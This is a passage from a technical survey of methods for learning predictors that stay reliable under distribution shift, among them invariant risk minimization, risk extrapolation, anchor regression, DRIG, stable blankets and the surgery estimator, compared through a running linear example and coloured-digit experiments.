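The shape of the digit therefore predicts Y correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but 10% in the test environment. In log-odds, the natural scale for cross-entropy, the shape provides evidence of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in every environment. If the two classes are equally common, the colour provides 1.39 in the first training environment and 2.20 in the second, so no single multiplier is optimal in both.

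The table gives the accuracy of small neural networks, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The last two rows are theoretical values.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

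ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than chance when the correlation between colour and label reversed. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% that colour alone gives on average, so it must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test environment.

The network trained on greyscale images shows what a model can achieve without colour information. Arjovsky and colleagues describe its advantage over IRMv1 as slight, but it is 6 points on the test images. IRMv1's results also varied more between runs. Their plots of the label's frequency against the network's output show that the IRMv1 model was closer to invariance than the ERM model. The curves still differed between environments for extreme outputs, which they attribute to the small number of examples there.

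*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, also reports unstable training and asks readers for settings that would fix it. The original code trains without any penalty at first, then jumps to a large one. The report suggests keeping a separate environment to decide when to stop training, which would raise the minimum number of environments to four: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. On a web page for the original paper, last updated in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues call making the idea work at scale "a thorny problem" but think it is too early to give up.

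Arjovsky and colleagues call the correlation with colour spurious, which it is in the sense that it changes between environments. But the colour is causally a child of the target, because the procedure generates it from the noisy label Y. It resembles the chest drain more than the grass behind the cow. It is also intervened on in the training data, where its flip rate changes from 0.2 to 0.1. Arjovsky argues that two environments are enough in problems of this form, because for almost any pair of flip rates, the invariant representation with the lowest error keeps the shape and discards the colour. The exceptions include pairs with equal rates. If the colour had flipped 15% of the time in both training environments, a rule based on colour would have been invariant across them, and IRM would have selected it over the shape because it is right 85% of the time instead of 75%.

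## Other invariance penalties and what each holds constant

IRMv1 tests the effect of rescaling the output, while other methods compare the risks themselves, their gradients, the distribution of the features or the average error. These methods can produce opposite results on the same data. In the running example, with s = 10 and s = 20, a strong IRMv1 penalty leaves only the parent, X₁, in the prediction rule, whereas several of the other methods leave only the child, X₂.

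### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks across the m training environments:

minimise over f: Σ R^e(f) + λ Var(R¹(f), …, R^m(f)).

The idea extends the worst case over mixtures of the training environments by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. In the coloured-digit experiment, the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. No mixture of the training environments gives 10%, but the weights 8 and −7 do, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so the test risk of any predictor is 8R¹ − 7R², where R¹ and R² are its risks in the two training environments. For example, a classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20%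 and 10% in training, and 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90% in the test environment. If the two training risks are equal, every such combination equals them, including the test risk.

Equal risks can also identify the causes of Y. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear models when the environments fix each input at three different values, the inputs include all the causes of Y, and the mechanism of Y never changes. Two values are not enough. If one environment fixes X₂ at 1 and another at −1, the rule aX₁ + bX₂ has the same risk in both for every b, because the risk depends on the square of the fixed value. A third value, such as 2, gives a different risk unless b = 0.

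The running example breaks the condition on the mechanism of Y because the variance of N changes. The parent rule has risks of 10 and 20, so its V-REx penalty is 25λ. The ERM rule, X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, has risks of 0.92 and 0.96 and a penalty of about 0.0004λ. A rule that predicts Y with X₂ alone has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments and no penalty. It is the only linear rule with equal risks, so V-REx converges on it as λ grows. IRMv1 instead gives the parent rule a penalty of 0 and the X₂ rule a penalty of 8λ. In a test environment where s = 10 shifts X₂ by 10, the V-REx rule has a risk of 101, compared with 88.8 for the ERM rule and 10 for the parent rule.

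Subtracting the variance of N from the risk in each environment would solve the problem, because the parent rule would then score 0 in both and V-REx would select it. But nobody knows this variance in advance. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of Y instead, which did not work. In the running example, the rule that always predicts zero then gets no penalty, because its risk equals the variance of Y.

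They also repeated the ten-dimensional experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues. When the noise in the child varied, the average squared error in the coefficients stayed below 0.01 for both their method and IRM. When the noise in the target varied instead, with unmixed inputs and no hidden variables, the error on the child's coefficients was 19.2 for their method and 0.10 for IRM.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the target doesn't. Invariance alone doesn't help there, because the best prediction from all the inputs is already the same in every environment. Equalising the risks makes a model of limited capacity devote more of that capacity to the inputs it predicts badly. Krueger and colleagues tested this on versions of the coloured digits in which the classes, digits or shades of colour were also unbalanced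 between environments, trying 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat random guessing, while V-REx beat it in only 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades of colour.

### A game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep the IRM constraint but change how training enforces it. Each environment e has its own final rule w^e, and the model predicts with the average of these rules:

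w_av = (w¹ + … + w^m)/m.

Training updates one environment's rule at a time to lower that environment's risk, while the other rules stay fixed. The process is at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one rule alone cannot lower its environment's risk.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted rules are also permitted. Linear rules meet this condition, as do ReLU neural networks of arbitrary depth. The proof uses the fact that an environment can move the average to any permitted rule by changing its own rule. At equilibrium, no environment can lower its risk this way, so the average must already be optimal for every environment.

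In the running example, a representation that contains only X₁ has an equilibrium, because a coefficient of 1 is best in both environments. There is no equilibrium when the representation contains both inputs, because the best coefficients differ between the environments. Each round of exact best responses raises the second environment's own coefficient of X₂ by 0.087 and lowers the first's by the same amount, so the two coefficients move apart indefinitely.

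One version of the method fixes the representation as the raw input. Ahuja and colleagues show that this loses nothing compared with any invertible representation, if an invariant predictor exists. But an invertible representation cannot discard the child, so this result does not help in the running example. Ahuja and colleagues also report accuracy similar to or better than IRM's, with much less variation between runs. Since the equilibria are the invariant predictors, the game can also retain a child that did not change during training.

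### Matching gradients and features

Gradient matching compares the direction in which each environment would push the model's parameters. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, give the penalties for three such methods:

- IGA penalises the average squared distance between each environment's gradient and the mean gradient, ‖∇R^e − mean ∇R‖².
- Fish subtracts λ times the average inner product ∇R^e · ∇R^f over pairs of environments, which rewards gradients that point the same way.
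- Fishr computes a gradient for every example, with respect to the final layer only, and penalises differences between environments in the variance of these gradients.

IGA has the same difficulty with noise as V-REx. For the parent rule in the running example, the derivative of the risk with respect to the coefficient of X₂ is −20 in one environment and −40 in the other. For the rule that uses only the child, X₂, all the derivatives agree, so a strong IGA penalty selects that rule. Fishr rejects both rules because only the zero rule has no penalty. The variance of the parent rule's gradients is proportional to s², so it is four times as large in the second environment. The Fish objective has no minimum when λ is large, because very bad predictions produce large gradients that agree, and the reward for this agreement exceeds the increase in risk.

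Other methods match the features instead of the gradients. The simplest penalises the squared distance between the mean features of each pair of environments. This is a basic form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can compare entire distributions when used with other kernels. CORAL compares covariance matrices, and its common implementation also compares means. These methods suit environments that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as camera brightness.

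Penalties that match feature means or covariances have trouble when the causes of the target change. If the only feature is the prediction aX₁ + bX₂, its mean is zero in both environments of the running example, so matching means has no effect. Its variance is ((a + b)² + b²)s + b², which is the same in both only if the rule always predicts zero. If instead the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20 while that of N stays at 10, strong covariance matching gives the rule 10(X₂ − X₁)/11, because subtracting X₁ removes the variable whose distribution changed. That rule has an average risk of 15.9, although another rule has a risk of 0.91 in both environments.

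Krueger and colleagues point out that a similar error arises in classification when class proportions differ between environments. Matching features forces the model to predict each class at the same rate in every environment. Matching them separately within each class avoids this error.

### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

Protection against interventions of any size is expensive if real changes are moderate. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced a method with an adjustable level of protection. An anchor A is an observed variable that influences the system from outside, such as an environment label. Let r = Y − f(X) be the residual of a linear rule f, with all variables centred. Anchor regression splits the squared error into the part that the anchor does not explain and the part that it does:

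minimise over f: E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ E[(E[r | A])²].

When the anchors are environment labels, the first term is the variance of the residuals within environments, and the second is γ times the squared mean residual of each environment, averaged over environments. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the mean residual must approach zero in every environment.

The guarantee applies to linear models in which the anchor shifts variables by adding to their equations. Let δ_A be the vector of shifts that the anchor causes in training. For any linear rule, the objective above equals the highest risk over all test shifts δ that satisfy

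δδᵀ ⪯ γ E[δ_A δ_Aᵀ],

where P ⪯ Q means that Q − P has no negative eigenvalues. In every direction, the test shift can therefore be up to √γ times the typical training shift, and the method minimises the worst case over all of these.

To apply this to a child of the target, let both training environments have s = 10 and intervene on X₂, with X₂ ← Y + M + 1 in one and X₂ ← Y + M − 1 in the other. The best choice of a is 1 − b, which makes the objective 10(1 − b)² + (1 + γ)b². This is smallest at b = 10/(11 + γ). The table shows the risk of the resulting rules when a test environment shifts X₂.

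| γ | Coefficient of the parent X₁ | Coefficient of the child X₂ | Risk with no shift | Risk with a shift of 3 | Risk with a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 8.29 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Limit as γ grows | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the shifts never exceed 3, the best setting is γ = 9, which splits the weight equally between parent and child. Even for shifts of up to 10, ten times those in training, the best rule keeps a small weight on the child. The parent rule is optimal only if the shifts have no limit.

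Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example of the same trade-off in which a hidden variable affects both Y and its only measured parent. The true causal coefficient is 1, and least squares gives 1.67. If a test environment shifts the parent by 1.8, the coefficient with the lowest risk is about 1.38, which anchor regression finds with γ = 1.8² = 3.24. Choosing γ is difficult because the training data do not show how large future shifts will be.

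The protection is also limited to the directions in which the anchor shifted variables during training. If no training environment shifts the child, no value of γ protects against a shift in it. The anchor is also allowed to shift the target or hidden variables, and the protection then covers those shifts. In another of their examples, the hidden variable shifts, and least squares predicts better than the causal rule at every size of shift.

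Anchor regression uses only differences in means. In the original running example every variable averages zero in both environments, so all values of γ give the ERM rule. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this restriction with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). Its objective is

minimise over f: R_min(f) + γ Σ ω_e (R^e(f) − R_min(f)),

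where R_min is the lowest risk in any training environment and the weights ω_e add up to 1. The theory requires a reference environment in which the noise and interventions are no larger than elsewhere, in every direction. DRIG then has the lowest worst-case risk over test environments whose noise has second moments up to those of the reference environment plus γ times the average excess in training. If the training environments differ only by shifts in the mean, it coincides with anchor regression.

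DRIG can therefore use changes in the noise of a child variable. If s stays at 10 and the variance of M rises from 1 to 100, anchor regression gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.17 for every γ. DRIG with equal weights gives 0.17 at γ = 1 and 0.02 at γ = 10.

In the original running example, though, DRIG puts more weight on the child, X₂, as γ grows. With equal weights, its objective is the ordinary risk at s = 10 + 5γ. At γ = 10 the coefficients are 1/61 and 60/61, and for large γ DRIG approaches the V-REx answer of using X₂ alone. That answer is right if future environments differ in the same way as the training environments did. If s rises to 1,000, the parent rule has a risk of 1,000, while X₂ alone still has a risk of 1. IRM guards against a change in the mechanism of X₂, which neither training environment contains. One cannot tell from the data whether such a change matters more than a change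 in s.

DRIG also protects only against shifts in directions that varied during training, but it covers more of those directions than anchor regression. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two directions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment adds noise to every variable. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that DRIG is no longer optimal when test shifts outside the training directions become large.

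The next table lists what each method compares and the rule it approaches in the original running example as its penalty grows. Each rule is written as a pair of coefficients, for the parent and the child respectively.

| Method | Quantity held constant | Limiting rule | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Zero gain from rescaling the output | (1, 0) | Checks no adjustment other than rescaling |
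| IRM games | Best final rule | (1, 0) | Can retain a child that did not change in training |
| V-REx | Risk | (0, 1) | Treats noise in the target as a fault in the rule |
| IGA | Gradient of the risk | (0, 1) | Same as V-REx |
| Fish | Direction of the gradients | None | Rewards large gradients |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradients | (0, 0) | Changes in noise or in the spread of the causes |
| Mean matching | Mean of the features | (1/16, 15/16) | Changes in variance |
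| Covariance matching | Covariance of the features | (0, 0) | Changes in the distribution of the causes |
| Anchor regression | Mean residual | (1/16, 15/16) | Changes in variance |
| DRIG | Risk relative to the easiest environment | (0, 1) | Directions that did not vary in training |

The disagreement comes from what changed in training. If the only change is an intervention on the child that alters the variance of M, then IRMv1, IRM games, V-REx, IGA, Fishr, covariance matching and DRIG all converge on the parent rule.

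### Removing a feature or only shrinking it

Methods that agree on which feature to drop can still differ in how completely they drop it. Wang and colleagues analyse this using mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. Their basic model has one feature. The representation multiplies it by w, and the final rule multiplies the result by θ, so the feature's overall weight is β = wθ. Training also includes weight decay, a standard penalty of μ(w² + θ²)/2 that keeps parameters small.

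Here c is the average product of the feature and the target, m is the curvature of the loss, and κ measures how strongly the feature responds to the environment. These letters differ slightly from the original notation. The quadratic penalty is λ₂κw²/2, with strength λ₂. The other penalty is λ₄κβ²/2, with strength λ₄, and it is quartic because β² = w²θ².

For a given β, the cheapest way to divide it between w and θ makes weight decay and the quadratic penalty together cost √(μ(μ + λ₂κ)) · |β|. The benefit of using a little of the feature is |c| · |β|. Both are proportional to |β|, so once the cost exceeds the benefit, the best weight is exactly zero. The quartic penalty is proportional to β² and is negligible when β is small, so it can never cancel the benefit completely. The resulting weight, which Wang and colleagues call the loading, is

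|β| = max(0, |c| − √(μ(μ + λ₂κ))) / (m + λ₄κ).

With the values from one of their tests (c = 0.5, m = 2.25, κ = 1 and μ = 0.2), the weight is 0.133 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty removes the feature at λ₂ = 1.05, but a quartic penalty leaves a weight of 0.003 at λ₄ = 100.

Wang and colleagues expand each published penalty around a feature weight of zero to see which terms it contains. Mean matching, CORAL with means and covariances, Gaussian MMD (which compares whole distributions) and IGA have a quadratic term, so they can remove a feature at a finite penalty strength λ. Covariance-only CORAL, Fishr and V-REx begin with a quartic term and shrink the feature gradually. IRMv1 also begins with a quartic term, but its higher-order terms have mixed signs, so the weight can rise and fall as λ increases, or drop suddenly when λ is large. Fish can suppress a feature when λ is small but becomes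 unstable when λ is large.

For one feature, the IRMv1 penalty in an environment is (qβ² − cβ)², where q is the average square of the feature. Near β = 0 this is roughly c²β², so the penalty is large for any predictive feature, even a stable one. The corresponding V-REx term depends on how much c varies between environments, so it does not penalise stable features, provided the zero rule has the same risk in every environment. In the running example those risks are 20 and 40, which adds a quadratic term to V-REx that favours using the child.

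By the same formula, a feature disappears when the penalty strength λ₂ reaches (c²/μ − μ)/κ, so a penalty can remove an unstable feature and keep a stable one only if the unstable feature has the lower threshold. Small samples lower the threshold of stable features, because even their means differ slightly between environments by chance. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the measured sensitivity κ of a stable feature was 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192. By the single-feature formula, mean matching would remove this feature at a strength of about 56 in the first case and about 3,000 in the second.

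The theory was tested on greyscale MNIST digits with a bright marker in one corner. The labels were noisy in the same way as in the coloured-digit experiment, and the marker, like the colour there, was a child of the target. The marker's frequency and its link to the label varied across four training environments. The marker alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 in training but only 0.15 in the test environments.

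In the first version, every environment contained the same digit images and the same flipped labels. ERM scored 0.215 in the test environments. At suitable penalty strengths, mean matching, V-REx and Fishr all scored between 0.73 and 0.74, close to the 0.75 that perfect digit recognition would give. They reduced the model's response to the marker to 1% or less of its value under ERM. IRMv1 and IGA began to damage digit recognition at lower penalty strengths than the other three.

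V-REx and Fishr suppressed the marker almost completely in the first version, although neither can remove a feature exactly. In the second version, the environments contained different images, matched for similarity, and each had about a quarter as many. V-REx scored 0.545 at the strength that Wang and colleagues highlight, and a stronger Fishr penalty removed more of the marker but harmed digit recognition. These results support the general pattern, but the contrast between quadratic and quartic penalties mattered less than the other differences between environments.

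With several features, the single sensitivity κ becomes a matrix that describes how combinations of features respond to the environment. Two features can each be unstable while their sum is stable. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the first feature is a signal plus a changing background, and the second is minus that background. Penalising each feature separately destroyed the useful sum, whereas a penalty built from the true matrix kept it and removed an unrelated shortcut. The standard methods did not do this consistently. Wang and colleagues could supply the true matrix because they had designed the data. They note that associations in finitely many training environments cannot uniquely determine the matrix without further structural assumptions or causal knowledge.

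## Effects of the target that did not change during training

In the running example with s = 10 and s = 20, IRMv1 drops the child X₂ only because the noise in the target Y changes. If the mechanisms of both Y and X₂ stay the same, nothing in the training data shows that X₂ could become unreliable, and a method that selects the invariant predictor with the lowest risk will use it.

### Reading invariance from a causal graph

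A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. To represent the environments, add a node E with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between them. A set S of inputs is invariant if it blocks every path between E and Y. Two rules determine whether a path is blocked:

- If the path passes through a variable Z as → Z → or ← Z →, including Z in S blocks it.
- If two arrows on the path meet at Z, as in → Z ←, the path is blocked unless S includes Z or a descendant of Z.

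The chest drain is an example of the rule about meeting arrows, because both a collapsed lung and the hospital's tendency to insert drains affect whether a patient has one. Among patients with drains, the probability of a collapsed lung therefore depends on the hospital, even if collapsed lungs are equally common everywhere.

When the environments change only the distribution of X₁, the graph is E → X₁ → Y → X₂. The only path from E to Y passes through X₁, so {X₁} is invariant. Adding the child X₂ opens no new path, so {X₁, X₂} is invariant too. If the environments also change the mechanism of X₂, the graph gains the path E → X₂ ← Y, and conditioning on any set containing X₂ opens that path.

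### The example in full

Let X₁ have variance 10 in one training environment and 40 in the other. In both, the noise N in Y has variance 10, and X₂ ← Y + M, where M has variance 1. If v is the variance of X₁, the risk of the rule aX₁ + bX₂ is

(1 − a − b)²v + 10(1 − b)² + b².

The risk is lowest when a + b = 1, which removes v from the formula, and b = 10/11. The best rule in both environments is therefore X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, with a risk of 0.91. The parent rule, whose prediction is X₁, has a risk of 10 in both.

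The IRMv1 penalty on the rule with the child is zero because no linear adjustment, including rescaling, would improve the rule in either environment. The V-REx penalty is also zero because the rule has the same risk in both environments. Both penalties are zero for the parent rule too, so the two rules differ only in training risk, which is 11 times lower for the rule with the child. ERM returns that rule, and raising λ does not change which rule is chosen. IRM games, IGA, anchor regression and DRIG also return it.

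Now suppose that X₁ has variance 10 in a test environment where someone intervenes on X₂.

| Equation for X₂ in the test environment | Risk of X₁/11 + 10X₂/11 | Risk of the parent rule |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ ← Y + M (unchanged) | 0.91 | 10 |
| X₂ ← M (unrelated to Y) | 19.1 | 10 |
| X₂ ← −Y + M (reversed effect) | 70.3 | 10 |

When X₂ is unrelated to Y, the error is 10X₁/11 + N − 10M/11, with variance 8.3 + 10 + 0.8 = 19.1. Reversing the effect makes the error 20X₁/11 + 21N/11 − 10M/11, with variance 33.1 + 36.4 + 0.8 = 70.3. For comparison, always predicting zero has a risk of 20.

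More data from the same two environments would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. The training distributions are compatible with both a future in which X₂ stays reliable and one in which it doesn't. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* describes this kind of situation in general terms. The training data leave a set of possible worst-case objectives, any of which could be the true one.

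A change in X₂ during training would provide the missing evidence. If M had variance 2 in the second environment, the best coefficients there would be (1/6, 5/6) instead of (1/11, 10/11), so {X₁, X₂} would no longer be invariant. However, IRM can retain even a changed child when there are too few environments.

### The stable blanket

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, describe the set of inputs that such a search should find. Their model has no hidden variables or loops, and no environment intervenes on Y. They construct the stable blanket in two steps:

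1. Remove every child of Y that the environments intervene on, along with all its descendants.
2. From the remaining inputs, take the smallest set that makes the others useless for predicting Y.

The result consists of the parents of Y, the remaining children, and the other parents of those children, so it always lies within the Markov blanket. It equals the Markov blanket when there are no interventions and shrinks to the parents when the environments intervene on every input.

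Suppose Y has another child, X₃ ← Y + noise of variance 1. The training environments change the mechanisms of X₁ and X₂ but not that of X₃, so the stable blanket is {X₁, X₃}. The table gives the risk of three rules when X₁ has variance 10. Each rule uses the coefficients that are best when X₂ and X₃ both equal Y plus noise of variance 1.

| Inputs used | Both children unchanged | X₂ unrelated to Y | X₂ reversed | X₃ unrelated to Y |
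|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents {X₁} | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stable blanket {X₁, X₃} | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 19.1 |
| Markov blanket {X₁, X₂, X₃} | 0.48 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 |

The stable blanket does much better than the parents as long as X₃ remains reliable. If X₃ fails, the stable blanket has the highest risk of the three because it puts nearly all its weight on that one child.

Pfister and colleagues prove that, among all sets of inputs for which the mean of Y given the set is the same in every possible environment, the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error averaged over those environments. Kühne and colleagues strengthen this result by proving that in every allowed environment, not just on average, the stable blanket has a risk at least as low as that of any rule that avoids the intervened children and their descendants. Its risk is therefore never higher than that of predicting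 from the parents alone.

Both results require test interventions to act on the same variables as the training interventions, though they may be far stronger. In the table, an intervention on X₃ breaks this condition. It must also be possible to identify from the data which variables are intervened on. Pfister and colleagues assume that whenever a set of variables fails to block a path from an intervention to Y, the mean of Y given that set differs between training environments.

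Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of any prediction rule if two conditions hold. First, for every possible environment, there must be another that differs only in that the intervened children are replaced with independent noise. Second, no unchanged child of Y may be a descendant of an intervened child. The stable blanket still does not have the lowest risk in every environment, because the Markov blanket has a lower risk when there is little or no intervention.

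### Estimating the stable blanket

Pfister and colleagues estimate the stable blanket with stabilized regression. This method fits a regression on each subset of inputs, tests whether the fit is stable across environments, and averages the predictions of the subsets that are both stable and close to the best in accuracy. Averaging limits the error from a single mistaken test. With more than about 15 variables, they screen the inputs and then sample subsets at random.

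The simulation compared stabilized regression with other methods on 1,000 data sets, each from a random linear model with ten inputs, four of them intervened on. The shifts were up to ten times larger in the test environments than in training. In 542 models the stable blanket equalled the Markov blanket, and most methods performed similarly. In the other 458, stabilized regression predicted better than least squares, anchor regression and an instrumental-variable method. The test interventions always acted on the same variables as in training, so the simulation satisfied the theorem's main condition by design.

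Ordinary regression can also learn to give almost no weight to an intervened child if the training interventions are strong enough. They give a small model with one parent and one child, in which all noise terms have variance 1 and the environments shift the child by amounts with variance V. The least-squares coefficient of the child is 1/(2 + V), which falls from 0.5 without shifts to 0.01 when V = 98. They also prove that, in linear models generally, the coefficients of all inputs outside the stable blanket approach zero as the interventions grow. Shifting the parent more strongly does not shrink the coefficient of a child that is not itself intervened on.

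### Genes in mouse livers

Pfister and colleagues developed stabilized regression for a biological problem, finding genes related to known metabolic pathways. They had data on gene activity and protein levels in the livers of mice from 57 inbred strains, fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet, and they used diet as the environment. For each target gene, they ran the method with and without the stability test. They compared the two runs to separate genes with a stable relation to the target from genes that predict it well but whose relation to it changes with diet.

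In one analysis, Pfister and colleagues used the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, as the target. The data covered 3,939 proteins in 315 samples. They screened the proteins down to 50 candidates and sampled 5,000 subsets of at most six. Of the 19 genes they labelled in the resulting plot, ten belong to the cholesterol pathway, three belong to adjacent pathways, three have a plausible connection, and three have no clear connection.

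In most cases, the method also recovered known members of seven pathways at least as well as competing methods, and often better. Its advantage was clearest for ribosome genes in the gene-activity data. For protein data, simply ranking genes by their correlation with the target often worked very well.

This is reasonable evidence that the method finds related genes, but weaker evidence that their relations to the target are stable. Knowing that a gene belongs to a pathway is not enough to tell whether its relation to the target would stay the same under a new intervention. A relation that is the same on both diets might still change with a drug or an infection.

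### Hidden variables and feedback loops

*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the construction to models where some causes are unmeasured or variables affect one another in a loop. In the graph, two-headed arrows join measured variables that share a hidden cause. These arrows enlarge the Markov blanket, because a variable connected to Y or one of its children through a chain of them can carry information about Y.

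Such chains can also connect interventions to Y. For example, the path E → X₂ ↔ X₃ ↔ X₄ ← Y is open given any set that contains all three inputs. Discarding X₂ or X₄, along with its descendants, blocks the path. The best set among the remaining inputs depends on which of the two is discarded, and Xiang calls each such set a stable frontier. If every choice leads to the same frontier, that frontier is the stable blanket. Xiang gives sufficient conditions for the frontiers to coincide.

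When the frontiers differ, it may not be possible to tell from the graph alone which one predicts best. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, one frontier contains a child of Y, X₁ ← aY + noise, and has a risk of 1/(1 + a²). The other consists of two variables connected to Y through hidden causes and has a risk of 0.75. The child is better when a = 2 (risk 0.2) but worse when a = 0.5 (risk 0.8). A rule that combines information from both frontiers beats either one for every a > 0, although no single invariant set contains them both. Searching over subsets is too restrictive here, and a method that learns its own features could do better.

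Kühne and colleagues also applied the construction to a laboratory device that shines coloured light past three pairs of sensors. The target was a binary quantity computed from a sensor in the first pair, and the interventions acted on the third pair. A simple graph suggested predicting from the colour settings alone, but statistical tests contradicted it, possibly because background light affects all the sensors. When this hidden cause is added to the graph, the best frontier also includes the second pair of sensors. A version of stabilized regression for classification chose the same inputs using data from three training environments and no graph. Its error was lower than that of a predictor using only the colour settings and stayed nearly constant under the interventions.

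Xiang treats all the variables in a feedback loop, such as the one between price and supply, as a unit. If an environment includes an intervention on any member of a loop that contains a child of Y, the whole loop and everything downstream of it must be excluded. This assumes that no intervention acts on a loop containing Y itself. Models with both hidden variables and loops need additional conditions, because the two sets of results cannot simply be combined.

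### Parents only, or stable children as well

The parent rule does not require predicting which mechanisms will change, and in the worked example ICP can recover it from the training data. But whenever the child remains reliable, using the parent rule gives a risk of 10 instead of 0.91.

How much that matters depends on how often the child's relation to Y changes. Suppose X₂ is unrelated to Y in a fraction p of future environments and keeps its training relation to Y in the rest, with X₁ at variance 10 throughout. The rule that includes the child has the lower average risk if p is below one half. If Y's effect on X₂ is reversed in those environments instead, p must be below about 13%. The parent rule has the lower worst-case risk if either change is possible at all.

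In some problems, predicting from the target's parents alone is hardly an option. Doctors diagnose lung cancer largely from its effects, such as symptoms and scan findings, which a model restricted to causes would have to ignore. Some effects of a disease depend on biology that varies little between hospitals, while others depend on how doctors respond to it. A collapsed lung changes how the lung looks on an X-ray at any hospital, but the presence of a drain depends on treatment. It is sensible to keep the first kind of effect and drop the second, but if every training hospital follows the same practice, telling the two apart requires outside knowledge.

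### Using a causal diagram to remove a mechanism

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) presents the surgery estimator, which builds a predictor from a causal diagram that marks the variables whose mechanisms are likely to change. These mechanisms need not have changed during training, and a single training environment can be enough.

In their main example, the target is lung cancer, which causes chest pain. Aspirin relieves the pain. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescription practice differs between hospitals, so the diagram marks aspirin as changeable. No non-empty set of inputs is invariant. Aspirin use is evidence about smoking, but the strength of that evidence depends on the hospital's practice. Chest pain has the same problem because it is a descendant of aspirin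 use.

The surgery estimator treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it from outside, which causal statisticians write as do(aspirin). Aspirin then carries no information about smoking, but still affects how to interpret the pain:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on prescription practice. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 5%. For a patient with chest pain, the formula gives a 31% probability of cancer without aspirin and 47% with it, because pain that persists despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer.

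The full procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the changeable variables on the diagram.
2. Treat those variables as assigned from outside, and list every set of other inputs that the prediction could use.
3. For each set, use a known algorithm to check whether the training data determine the resulting prediction, given the diagram.
4. Among the predictions that pass, keep the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

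Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor this procedure returns is stable under changes to the marked mechanisms, and that the procedure fails only if no stable predictor of this kind exists. It covers every case in which an invariant set of inputs gives a stable prediction, and some in which none does. It can also allow for changes in the target's own mechanism. In the worked example, marking X₂ as changeable gives the parent rule, because a value assigned to X₂ from outside carries no information about Y. Leaving X₂ unmarked gives the rule that includes the child. The training data were not enough to determine which rule to use, so the choice now depends on an explicit assumption in the diagram.

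Surgery can also use information that the stable blanket discards. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin flip and X₂ is an intervened child of Y in both training and test environments. Another child, X₁, equals Y when X₂ = 0 and differs from Y with probability 10% when X₂ = 1. The stable blanket is empty because X₁ is a descendant of X₂, so the best prediction based on it is a probability of one half, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The surgery estimator uses X₂ only to determine how reliable X₁ is, and its error never exceeds 0.09.

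But surgery does not always have the lower worst-case risk. In another of their examples, surgery has an error of 0.25 in training but 0.75 in one possible test environment, while the stable blanket's error is 0.67 in every possible test environment. The procedure chooses surgery because it compares candidates only on training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove worst-case optimality under squared loss only in special cases, such as when the surgery prediction reduces to an ordinary regression on an invariant set.

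Simulations of the aspirin example varied how strongly smoking affected prescriptions. Ordinary regression was the most accurate near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as conditions moved away from them. The surgery estimator remained stable and was more accurate than the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which could use only the empty set of predictors.

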